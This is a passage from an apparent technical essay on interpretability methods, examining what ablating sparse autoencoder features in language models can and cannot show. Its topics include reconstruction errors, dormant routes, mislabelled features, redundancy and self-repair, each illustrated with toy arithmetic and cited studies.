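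Error nodes can cause a false null in another way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that a model rebuilt from transcoders and error terms behaves like the original only on the given input, because the errors are specific to that input. If a researcher ablates a feature inside the rebuilt model, the errors at later layers keep the values they had while the feature was present, and can carry traces of it to the output. In the original model, the ablation would have changed the activations at those layers. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by perturbing the original model, which avoids this problem.

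### A remainder along the feature's own direction

In the simplest case, part of a feature remains in the error because the encoder underestimates the feature's strength, as in the earlier example where it returned 3 for a strength of 4. A JumpReLU or TopK encoder can make this worse by setting a weak occurrence of the feature to zero. The feature's entire contribution is then in the error, and ablating the feature changes nothing.

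The researcher can test for a remainder by projecting the error onto the decoder direction. With d scaled to length 1 and z adjusted to match, the remainder is

r = e · d

In the earlier example, r is 1. The projection takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model again, and the researcher can report it for every token on which the feature was ablated.

The projection doesn't show where the remainder came from. An SAE has many more directions than the activation vector has entries, so the directions have to overlap. A missing feature with strength 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to d also produces r = 1, although it may have nothing to do with the concept. Comparing r on tokens where the concept is present and tokens where it is absent can help. If r is the same on both, the remainder is probably not an underestimate of this feature. However, a missing feature that usually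 occurs together with the ablated one would also make r differ between the two sets of tokens.

To find out whether the remainder matters to the model, the researcher can remove it. One option is to delete everything that lies along d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

This takes out the feature's contribution and the remainder, but also whatever other features contribute along d. If the model's output changes, any of the three could be responsible. A narrower edit spares the other features:

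h′ = h − (z + r)d

If plain ablation has no effect but this second edit has a large one, the null result depended on what the error held along d. It remains unclear whether that remainder belonged to the feature or to something that overlaps with it. If the second edit also has no effect, a remainder along d does not explain the null result on those inputs, though the concept could still be present in other directions.

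If the stream has a large constant component along d, setting that component to its average over general text is safer than deleting it.

### A part of the concept the SAE never learned

An SAE can also miss part of a concept altogether, or give it no feature of its own. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that standard training ignores effects on the output, so the SAE tends to neglect features that have small activations but influence the output strongly. A neglected feature that remains in the error could make up a tiny share of the error's length and still be enough to sustain a behaviour.

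Researchers have found a single direction in chat models associated with refusing harmful requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not express this direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat as a combination of a few interpretable features. The feature most related to refusal was coarse and worked less well for steering than the direction itself. The concept was either missing from the SAE or split across many features, so ablating that one feature would be a poor test of whether the model needs the refusal direction.

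In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar for harmful intent using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activation vectors. They trained the probes to recognize prompts in which the user wants something harmful, then tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals. Probes on the full residual stream were nearly perfect, but probes trained only on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse on the new data. Since the full vector is the reconstruction plus the error, the reconstruction must have lost some information that the error supplies. This is fairly direct evidence that an error can contain part of a concept, although the comparison did not involve ablating any features.

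The corresponding test after an ablation is to train one probe for the concept on the error e and another on the edited vector h′ that the later layers receive, then test both on texts not used in training. If the probe on h′ does as well as a probe on the untouched h, the concept is still readable after the edit. The probe on e helps show whether the error still carries the concept or only the other features do.

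A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Decodability is Not Causality* distinguishes the features a probe relies on from the features the model's output is sensitive to, and ablates each set. A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as accented letters in French text.

The probe may also detect the SAE's own mistakes. Suppose the encoder returns 4 for a feature whose true strength is 3. Subtracting 4 then leaves the stream at −1 along d wherever the feature was active, while it stays at 0 elsewhere. A probe could separate the two kinds of token perfectly using the −1, even though the edit removed all of the original signal. In a related case, Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction predicted half the variance of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this may mislead because that error is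 partly a function of the reconstruction.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the concept may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probe may be poorly trained. In the preliminary work on Gemma-2-2B, probes on the error at first seemed to beat probes on the whole residual stream, but that advantage vanished with a better training method.

Marks and colleagues went further by retraining a classifier after the ablation. They first trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then removed the features they judged irrelevant to profession, 55 in Pythia-70M and 43 in Gemma-2-2B, and retrained the final linear layer on the same biased data. This retraining could have made the classifier rely again on any gender information left in the model.

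After gender-related SAE features were removed and the classifiers retrained, the reconstruction error mostly did not bring gender back into their answers. On a balanced set of biographies, the original classifiers' answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time for Pythia and 81.9% for Gemma. After removal and retraining, they matched 52.0% and 52.4% of the time, where 50% is chance. Removing random features instead had essentially no effect. This is encouraging evidence that ablating SAE features can remove most of a concept's influence. But profession also predicted the labels perfectly in the biased data, so the retrained layer could succeed without using gender. Training a probe for gender on the ablated model would be a stricter test of whether the gender information was gone.

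Some benchmarks score SAEs by ablating their features. *ReSAE* uses two of them. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether ablating the features tied to a concept changes the relevant probe's score, and Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether ablation can remove unwanted information while keeping what the task needs. *ReSAE*'s new SAEs did better on the first at small numbers of features and usually worse on the second. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found both metrics unreliable at their standard settings and advises against using them to evaluate SAEs. A good score on either is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features capture a whole concept.

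### A concept with more than one direction

Ablating a feature removes at most one direction, but some concepts occupy several. Engels and colleagues cite earlier findings of circular representations, which need at least two dimensions, in Mistral and Llama.

In a made-up example, a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at the far right. A researcher removes the horizontal direction, d, completely. The days still have seven different heights: 0 for Monday, then about 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, so a later layer could in principle distinguish all seven. If the SAE has a feature for the horizontal direction and none for the vertical one, all the surviving information is in the error, yet the error's projection onto d would be zero.

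Researchers can test for what remains by removing more directions. They train a probe for the concept on the edited vector, remove the direction the probe uses, and repeat with a new probe on what is left until probes do no better than chance. If the behaviour survives the removal of one direction but not of three, a null result for the single feature was misleading.

This procedure can't separate one concept with three dimensions from three concepts that tend to occur together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how hard that distinction can be, since it reports several geometrically distinct refusal-related directions that had much the same effect in steering. Each made the model refuse more often, and they differed mainly in the style of refusal, from explicit appeals to policy to requests for clarification. One could call this a single concept with several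 directions, or several concepts with a common result. A researcher who ablates one of the directions would need to say whether the test concerns refusing at all or refusing in a certain way.

Removing more directions takes more out of the residual stream, and removing enough of them will damage almost any behaviour. For comparison, the researcher therefore needs to remove the same number of other directions with similar variance.

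### Removing the error along with the feature

A researcher can run a more general test without knowing what form the leftover takes. They remove the feature twice, once with the reconstruction error in place and once without it, and compare the two effects. The scores below are invented and could represent the gap between two logits.

| Run | Input to the later layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | h | 4.0 |
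| Feature removed | h − zd | 3.9 |
| Error removed | h − e | 3.0 |
| Feature and error removed | h − e − zd | 0.5 |

Removing the feature worsens performance by 0.1 when the reconstruction error is kept and by 2.5 when it is left out. The feature appears to do almost nothing in the first comparison and to be important in the second, which is what we would expect if the error contained a substitute for it.

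Another explanation is that the model is more fragile without the error, so that almost any further removal would hurt its performance. The researcher can check this by removing other features of similar strength, with and without the error. If the effect without the error is also about 2.5, the result is not specific to this feature. If it is 0.2, fragility is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the error need not contain the same concept as the feature. The feature might respond to French grammar, for example, while the error contains a different cue that leads to the same answer, such as the name of a French city.

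Removing the reconstruction error entirely is also a crude edit. A gentler one replaces it with the error from another input that lacks the concept, which roughly preserves the error's size and general character. However, the borrowed error can bring in false information from the other input, a problem called spoofing.

The test can also miss a substitute if it removes the error at only one layer. In the preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-2B, averaging the errors in a few neighbouring early or middle layers did only moderate harm, but averaging them across eight consecutive layers, from about 11 to 18, lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. If the errors of neighbouring layers overlap this much, a feature can still look inert when the researcher removes both it and the error at its layer.

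## When removal changes the output: what a positive effect shows

An ablation is an experiment on the model, with tighter controls than are possible in most sciences. In a drug trial, doctors have to compare different patients, or the same patient at different times. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt twice, with and without a feature, and hold everything else fixed. If the outputs differ by more than rounding noise, the edit caused the difference, even if the SAE is poor or the feature's label is wrong.

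If the output changes when a researcher subtracts a feature's vector, the subtraction caused the change, but subtracting some other vector could also have changed the output. The effect therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the feature for the proposed purpose. The effect may run through a route that the unmodified model doesn't use, the edit may remove part of another feature, or the feature's label may be wrong.

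### Effects through a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can change the output exactly as expected through a route that is inactive in normal runs. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher stores an activation from a run on input A and inserts it into a run on input B. To patch a single direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation vector that lies along v:

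h′ = h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B))v

Ablation is similar, except that the new value is usually zero instead of a value from another input.

A toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it is always zero, but setting it to any other value would change the output.

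Suppose a researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the direction that carries x should give the same output, but here the third value did not change. The disconnected first value determined the size of the edit, and the dormant second value passed the edit on to the output.

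Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the "Mary and Tom" example. The model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying this information. DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best changes the answer as intended. Patching the direction it found among the MLP neurons of layer 8 reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 46.7%.

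Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. Patching all its neurons at once widened the gap by 8%. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected. When the researchers left out the disconnected part of the direction, patching it reduced the gap by only 13.5%, down from 46.7%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which contain nothing learned about names.

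### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that real activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that faithfully tracks a variable will usually have a disconnected part. Dropping that part could then make a sound direction look illusory.

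One example is the third hidden value of the toy network, which carries x by construction. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along only the connected part of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. The connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), with a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger, but with the rescaled direction the formula gives an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, and the two directions therefore have the same connected part after rescaling. The toy network is too small for this test to separate them, so this result is little evidence about how the test performs on GPT-2.

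Their criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a logit gap can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that an effect of this size matters, because circuits often spread a signal over several components and three such effects together could change the answer.

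Makelov and colleagues also concede that their result could have another explanation. The layer might contain two directions that both encode the name's position and normally cancel out, and the patch might change only one of them. They think this is less likely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That reasonably describes what a network can do when edited, but claiming that the unmodified model uses a direction requires more evidence.

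### The same problem in an ablation

Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the patching problem with the activation vector h = (2, 0, 1) and an output equal to the second coordinate plus the third. The ablation version here is new arithmetic on that vector, not a published result. Suppose an SAE represents h with three features:

- feature 1 has direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and activation √2
- feature 2 has direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 and activation √2
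- feature 3 has direction (0, 0, 1) and activation 1

Their contributions are (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which add up to h exactly.

| Features removed | Vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Feature 1 | (1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| Feature 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Feature 3 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the clean run, the third coordinate supplies the whole output. Removing feature 1 still lowers the output from 1 to 0, as removing feature 3 does, so both features look essential. Removing feature 1 has this effect because it changes the second coordinate from 0 to −1, which cancels the third. The reconstruction error is zero, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

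The numbers alone can't rule out that the model uses both features, with feature 1 adding 1 to the output and feature 2 subtracting 1. But if the network computes the first coordinate as a single quantity and always leaves the second at zero, the +1 and −1 come only from how the SAE divides the vector. Removing both features together is an easy check, and here it leaves the output at 1.

An SAE is less likely than DAS to produce such a direction, because its training doesn't select for effects on the output. Feature 1 on its own would also reconstruct the vector badly, since it adds to a coordinate that should be zero. The problem therefore arises only if at least one other feature cancels the unwanted part, as in the earlier zero-error construction, where two features lean away from the true direction on opposite sides. The risk is probably greater when a researcher ablates thousands of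 features and reports those with the largest effects, because this does select for effects on the output.

### How common are dormant routes?

Edits often produce activation vectors unlike any the model normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found this for several standard methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Such a shift can be harmless. If later weights W map a change v in the activation h to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the next computation is unaffected. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't detect. They add that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made.

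Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B to test how readily interventions use such pathways. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and become active only when an edit pushes later layers out of their normal state. Switching a pathway off then shows which interventions depended on it.

DAS found these pathways easily. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes ran mainly through planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. On this task, the edited vector's distance to the nearest natural vector did worse than chance at identifying these cases, so a researcher can't rule out such a pathway in an ablation just by showing that the edited vector is close to a natural one.

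The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen held each later MLP neuron within the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a form of DAS that they barred from the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such activity.

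A similar check would work on the ablation example above. Holding the second coordinate at its natural value of zero after removing feature 1 would restore the output to 1.

The low figure needs some caution, though, because the same check caught 80–94% of the cases that depended on planted pathways with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations of ordinary values. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, and none of the interventions ablated an SAE feature. Dormant pathways that involve out-of-range neurons are probably rare in ordinary experiments, but the frequency of those that involve unusual combinations of ordinary values remains largely unmeasured.

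### Overlapping directions

Because the feature directions of an SAE overlap, removing one feature can take away part of what later layers read as another. Suppose two active features have directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.5, and activations of 2 and 3. A later layer that reads the stream along d₂ receives

(2d₁ + 3d₂) · d₂ = 2 × 0.5 + 3 = 4

Removing feature 1 reduces the signal that the layer reads by a quarter, from 4 to 3, although feature 2 still has an activation of 3 in the edited code. If the layer responds only to a signal of at least 3.5, the behaviour stops. The researcher may then conclude that the model uses feature 1 for this behaviour, when the layer was detecting feature 2 and feature 1 only happened to add to the signal.

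Overlap between two decoder directions doesn't guarantee such a side effect. If a later layer reads feature 2 along a direction perpendicular to d₁, removing feature 1 won't change that reading. The effect depends on the later layers' weights, so cosine similarities can only identify features that might be affected.

The researcher can test a suspect by removing only the part of feature 1 that is perpendicular to d₂:

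h′ = h − z₁(d₁ − (d₁ · d₂)d₂)

In the example, the later layer would still receive 4. If the ablation's effect disappears under this narrower edit, it probably depended on the overlap with feature 2. If the effect remains, overlap with feature 2 isn't the explanation, though overlap with some other feature could be. Protecting more features at once leaves less of feature 1 to remove, and eventually a null result would mean very little.

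SAE features are learned, so they needn't be as close to orthogonal as random directions, which have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in GPT-2 small's residual stream. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialized feature also carries a more general property. A feature for the word "snake" might carry the information that the word begins with S. Removing it could then damage performance on a spelling task, and a researcher who saw only that result might call it a spelling feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend examining groups of features and the side effects of removing them.

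### A real effect with the wrong label

Even if the effect runs through a normal route and no other feature is involved, the feature's label may be wrong. Many studies look for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But reasoning text contains many characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore", and a feature that responds only to those words would pass the comparison too.

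Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this possibility in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly, then inserted a few of them into the ordinary text. Activation rose significantly in 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

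That figure is raised by two choices: the range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the 14 combinations that they report in most detail, a few inserted words still had a large effect, at least 0.8 standard deviations, on the activation of 23% to 66% of features, depending on the combination.

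They examined 248 of the remaining features with the help of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to produce counterexamples that worked. By the study's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal academic wording.

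The criteria are strict, requiring a genuine feature to be unaffected by words associated with reasoning and by rewording that preserves the logic. It is unclear how many features with sound labels would pass ten rounds of adversarial testing. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature could mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features. The result is good evidence against labels based only on comparing two kinds of text, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain nothing related to reasoning.

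Ma and colleagues amplified three of these features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct but did not ablate any. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. They describe the steering results as minimal changes or degradations, but the fall to 13.6% is large and leaves accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That drop may only show that a strong push in this direction disrupts the model's answers, so it is not proof that the feature matters for reasoning, even if its label suggests that it does.

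An ablation could mislead in the same way. If a model tends to check its work after writing "wait", removing a feature that promotes the word could lower the model's accuracy on mathematics. The effect would be real, even though the feature only promotes a word. A separate problem is that features can track a behaviour without affecting it.

### Predictions that could fail

A researcher can test a feature's label more strictly by deriving predictions from it before running the ablation. Suppose the candidate labels are "the word 'wait'" and "reconsidering a previous step". If the first is right, removing the feature should make "wait" less likely even in a sentence about a bus stop, and should have little effect when the model corrects itself in other words. If the second is right, removal should reduce corrections however the model phrases them, and should not affect "wait" in the bus stop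 sentence. A drop in mathematics scores would fit both labels, so the researcher couldn't use it to choose between them.

Effects outside the target behaviour help test a feature's label, because a wrong label will usually lead to wrong predictions about some of them. If the ablation also damages behaviours that the label implies it should spare, the feature is less specific than its label suggests. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the finding of an effect on the target behaviour can still be valid in that case. Testing whether this effect is larger than that of removing a comparable random feature requires separate controls.

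### Values from a contrasting input

Counterfactual ablation, described earlier, avoids setting the feature to values it never takes. For a claim about plural subjects, for example, the replacement could be the feature's activation on the same sentence with a singular subject.

A natural value for one feature can still produce an unnatural combination. Makelov and colleagues used values from real contrasting sentences in GPT-2, and the dormant route still appeared. In the ablation example, suppose the contrasting input has the activation vector (0, 0, 0). Feature 1 is zero on that input, so swapping in its value is the same as the misleading ablation.

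Swapping larger units also helps. In GPT-2, patching one direction in the MLP layer closed nearly half the logit gap, while patching the whole layer slightly widened it. When a part has a much larger effect than the whole, this suggests that the edit has separated things that normally cancel or occur together. In the ablation example, swapping features 1 and 2 together gives (0, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

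### What reads the feature

The most direct way to connect an effect to the model's own computation is to find the components that read the feature. Makelov and colleagues did this for a second direction, which DAS found in GPT-2's residual stream just after layer 8. On average, patching it reversed the model's preference between the two names, and it changed the answer in 74.8% of cases.

Earlier work had identified three attention heads in later layers that use the name's position to choose the right name. The researchers checked whether these heads could read the new direction. About 91% of its length lay in the part of the stream that the heads' query weights read, compared with about half for a random direction. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the heads' attention from one name to the other. Leaving out the part of the new direction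 that the heads don't read reduced the effect only slightly, from 140.7% of the logit gap to 127.5%.

They also found that the attention heads already known to supply the position information write to this direction. Together, these results show what writes to the direction, what reads from it, and an effect consistent with both. This is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than the effect alone. But the analysis relied on a detailed earlier account of the task, which researchers don't have for most behaviours.

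### Predicting effects from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares a feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the model's own weights, using no example texts. Multiplying the encoder vector by the token embeddings indicates which input tokens tend to activate the feature. Multiplying the decoder direction by the final output weights indicates which next tokens it promotes. For example, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

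The method also multiplies the decoder direction by the query and key weights of the next attention layer. An attention head compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to determine how much the token attends to each of them. A feature can therefore change which tokens a token attends to, or how much attention it receives, without promoting any recognizable word.

The researchers tested these predictions by ablation in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose features that the weights linked to a coherent group of output tokens, ablated each on the prompt that activated it most, and paired it with a comparison feature of matched size. Removing the chosen feature changed the predicted token's logit more than removing the comparison feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the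 comparison features. Features that the weights linked to attention also had larger effects on the predicted attention pattern than their comparison features, with median ratios of 43 or more for queries and 9 to 37 for keys.

A correct prediction of this kind is more informative than an effect someone explains afterwards, because the prediction uses the weights to identify in advance where the change should appear. But some of these successes are close to guaranteed, since subtracting a direction that points towards a token's output weights in the last layers will almost inevitably change that token's logit. The test also measured only the size of the logit's change, not whether the logit rose or fell as predicted.

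The method covers only some features and routes. By the study's thresholds, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models had coherent output tokens. The attention analysis stops at the next layer, so it can miss a feature that mainly affects a component ten layers later. A list of promoted tokens may also be too narrow to confirm or reject a label that refers to reasoning or refusal.

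Weights also can't distinguish a dormant route from one in normal use, because they describe what would happen if a signal were present. In the ablation example, the dot product of the output weights (0, 1, 1) and feature 1's contribution (1, 1, 0) is 1. This correctly predicts that removing feature 1 will lower the output by 1, even though the second coordinate is zero in the clean run. To see that the route was dormant, the researcher has to check the second coordinate's activation before the edit.

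## When removal changes nothing: redundancy, self-repair and weak tests

If removing a feature leaves the output unchanged, the model can produce that output without the feature on those inputs. The model may still use the feature when it is present, though researchers often conclude that it doesn't. Even when the edit is perfect, another feature may have the same effect, later layers may offset the loss, or the experiment may be too weak to detect the change. Part of the concept can also survive in the reconstruction error, as described earlier, but several of the problems below would arise even without that error.

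### Two features that can each produce the output

Suppose a later unit fires when its input reaches 1, and two active features, A and B, each add 1.5 to that input.

| Features left in place | Input to the unit | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Yes |
| B only | 1.5 | Yes |
| A only | 1.5 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Two features form an OR gate when either one is enough to make a unit fire. A researcher who removes them one at a time gets two null results and may conclude that both are inert, although removing both together would stop the unit from firing.

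*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) compares OR gates with AND and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes a separate amount to the output. The next table shows how much of an output of 1 disappears in each case, assuming the ADDER gate's two inputs contribute 0.5 each.

| Gate | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
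|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three gates, only the OR gate has inputs that single ablations miss. Chen and colleagues looked for all three among the connections between components of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the "Mary and Tom" example. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect on the output. This is partly a result of their method, which identified OR gates by looking for connections that seemed unimportant when disrupted but important when restored in a disrupted run. A more informative finding is that the inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same known function, as one would expect of backup paths.

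### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long known this problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that ablation studies rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only Suzy or only Billy had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this test. This is called overdetermination, and the OR gate above has the same structure.

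In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Similarly, a network can have a backup component that contributes only when the main one is missing. Mueller suggests that ablating one component at a time would find the main component and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup partly replaces the main component. If it replaces it fully, removing either one changes nothing, so both look inert.

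Overdetermination in networks can also be a matter of degree. Mueller imagines two neurons that both promote the names of countries, one detecting geographical terms and the other political terms. If the unit they feed levels off at high input, removing either neuron alone makes little difference on questions that contain both kinds of term.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so removing one cause has a measurable effect. This kind of redundancy may therefore shrink the effect more often than it hides it completely.

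The evidence for something like preemption is better. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a case in GPT-2 small where three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit gap between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss, as their combined direct contribution to the gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. These backups were already contributing before the removal, so they don't exactly match Billy's rock.

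### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. At the final token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

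They measured a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. Its total effect is how far that logit moves when the researcher removes the layer and recomputes all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the removal also deprives later layers of input.

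The later layers offset the loss in two ways. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, as when layer 20 compensated for layer 18. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which often push the top answer's logit down in the unmodified model, pushed it down less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

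A toy model separates the two responses. A component contributes x, which normally equals some value u, and the output is

y = x + f

where f is the contribution of later layers. Under erasure, f = −x, so the later layers cancel whatever the component adds, and y is always 0. Under self-repair, f = 0 while the component works normally and f = u after its removal, so y is always u.

The ablation has no effect in either case. This correctly reflects the component's lack of net effect on the unmodified model's output under erasure, but under self-repair the component supplies the entire output, so it would be a mistake to call it unused. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by measuring f in a normal run.

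One suggested cause of self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so might lead it to develop backups. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features also show the Hydra effect.

### Self-repair after the removal of one attention head

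Removing a whole layer is a drastic edit, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads on general text, in models from several families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

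where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. An average effect near zero can therefore result from real losses and gains that cancel out. Researchers should check individual prompts before reporting a null result.

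Part of the self-repair came from the normalization effect described earlier. Rushing and Nanda estimate, roughly, that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. How often it occurs can depend on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, they examined the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Zero ablation reduced the normalization factor on all of these tokens, which amplified the rest of the stream, and resample ablation did so on about 91%.

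They also traced some self-repair to individual MLP neurons that erase part of a head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect on a given token, but they differed between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

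Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They also warned that some of it may be a side effect of pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.

### Compensation as a fixed response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the first of these conclusions in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that apparent self-repair comes from a fixed response already present in the unmodified model. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after the damage from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

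Four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the classification.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference is Δ = a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

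a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which favours neither verdict, and at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement.

Every ablation corresponds to a dose on this scale, but researchers don't usually choose the dose. Zero ablation corresponds to λ = 2m/Δ. If a neuron's activation is 6 on one statement and 2 on the partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the partner's value. If the two activations are 6 and 5, the dose is −11. If a sparse feature's activation is 6 on one statement and 0 on the partner, the dose is exactly −1. Zero ablation is then the same as swapping in the partner's value, which is another reason to consider zero a natural choice for sparse features.

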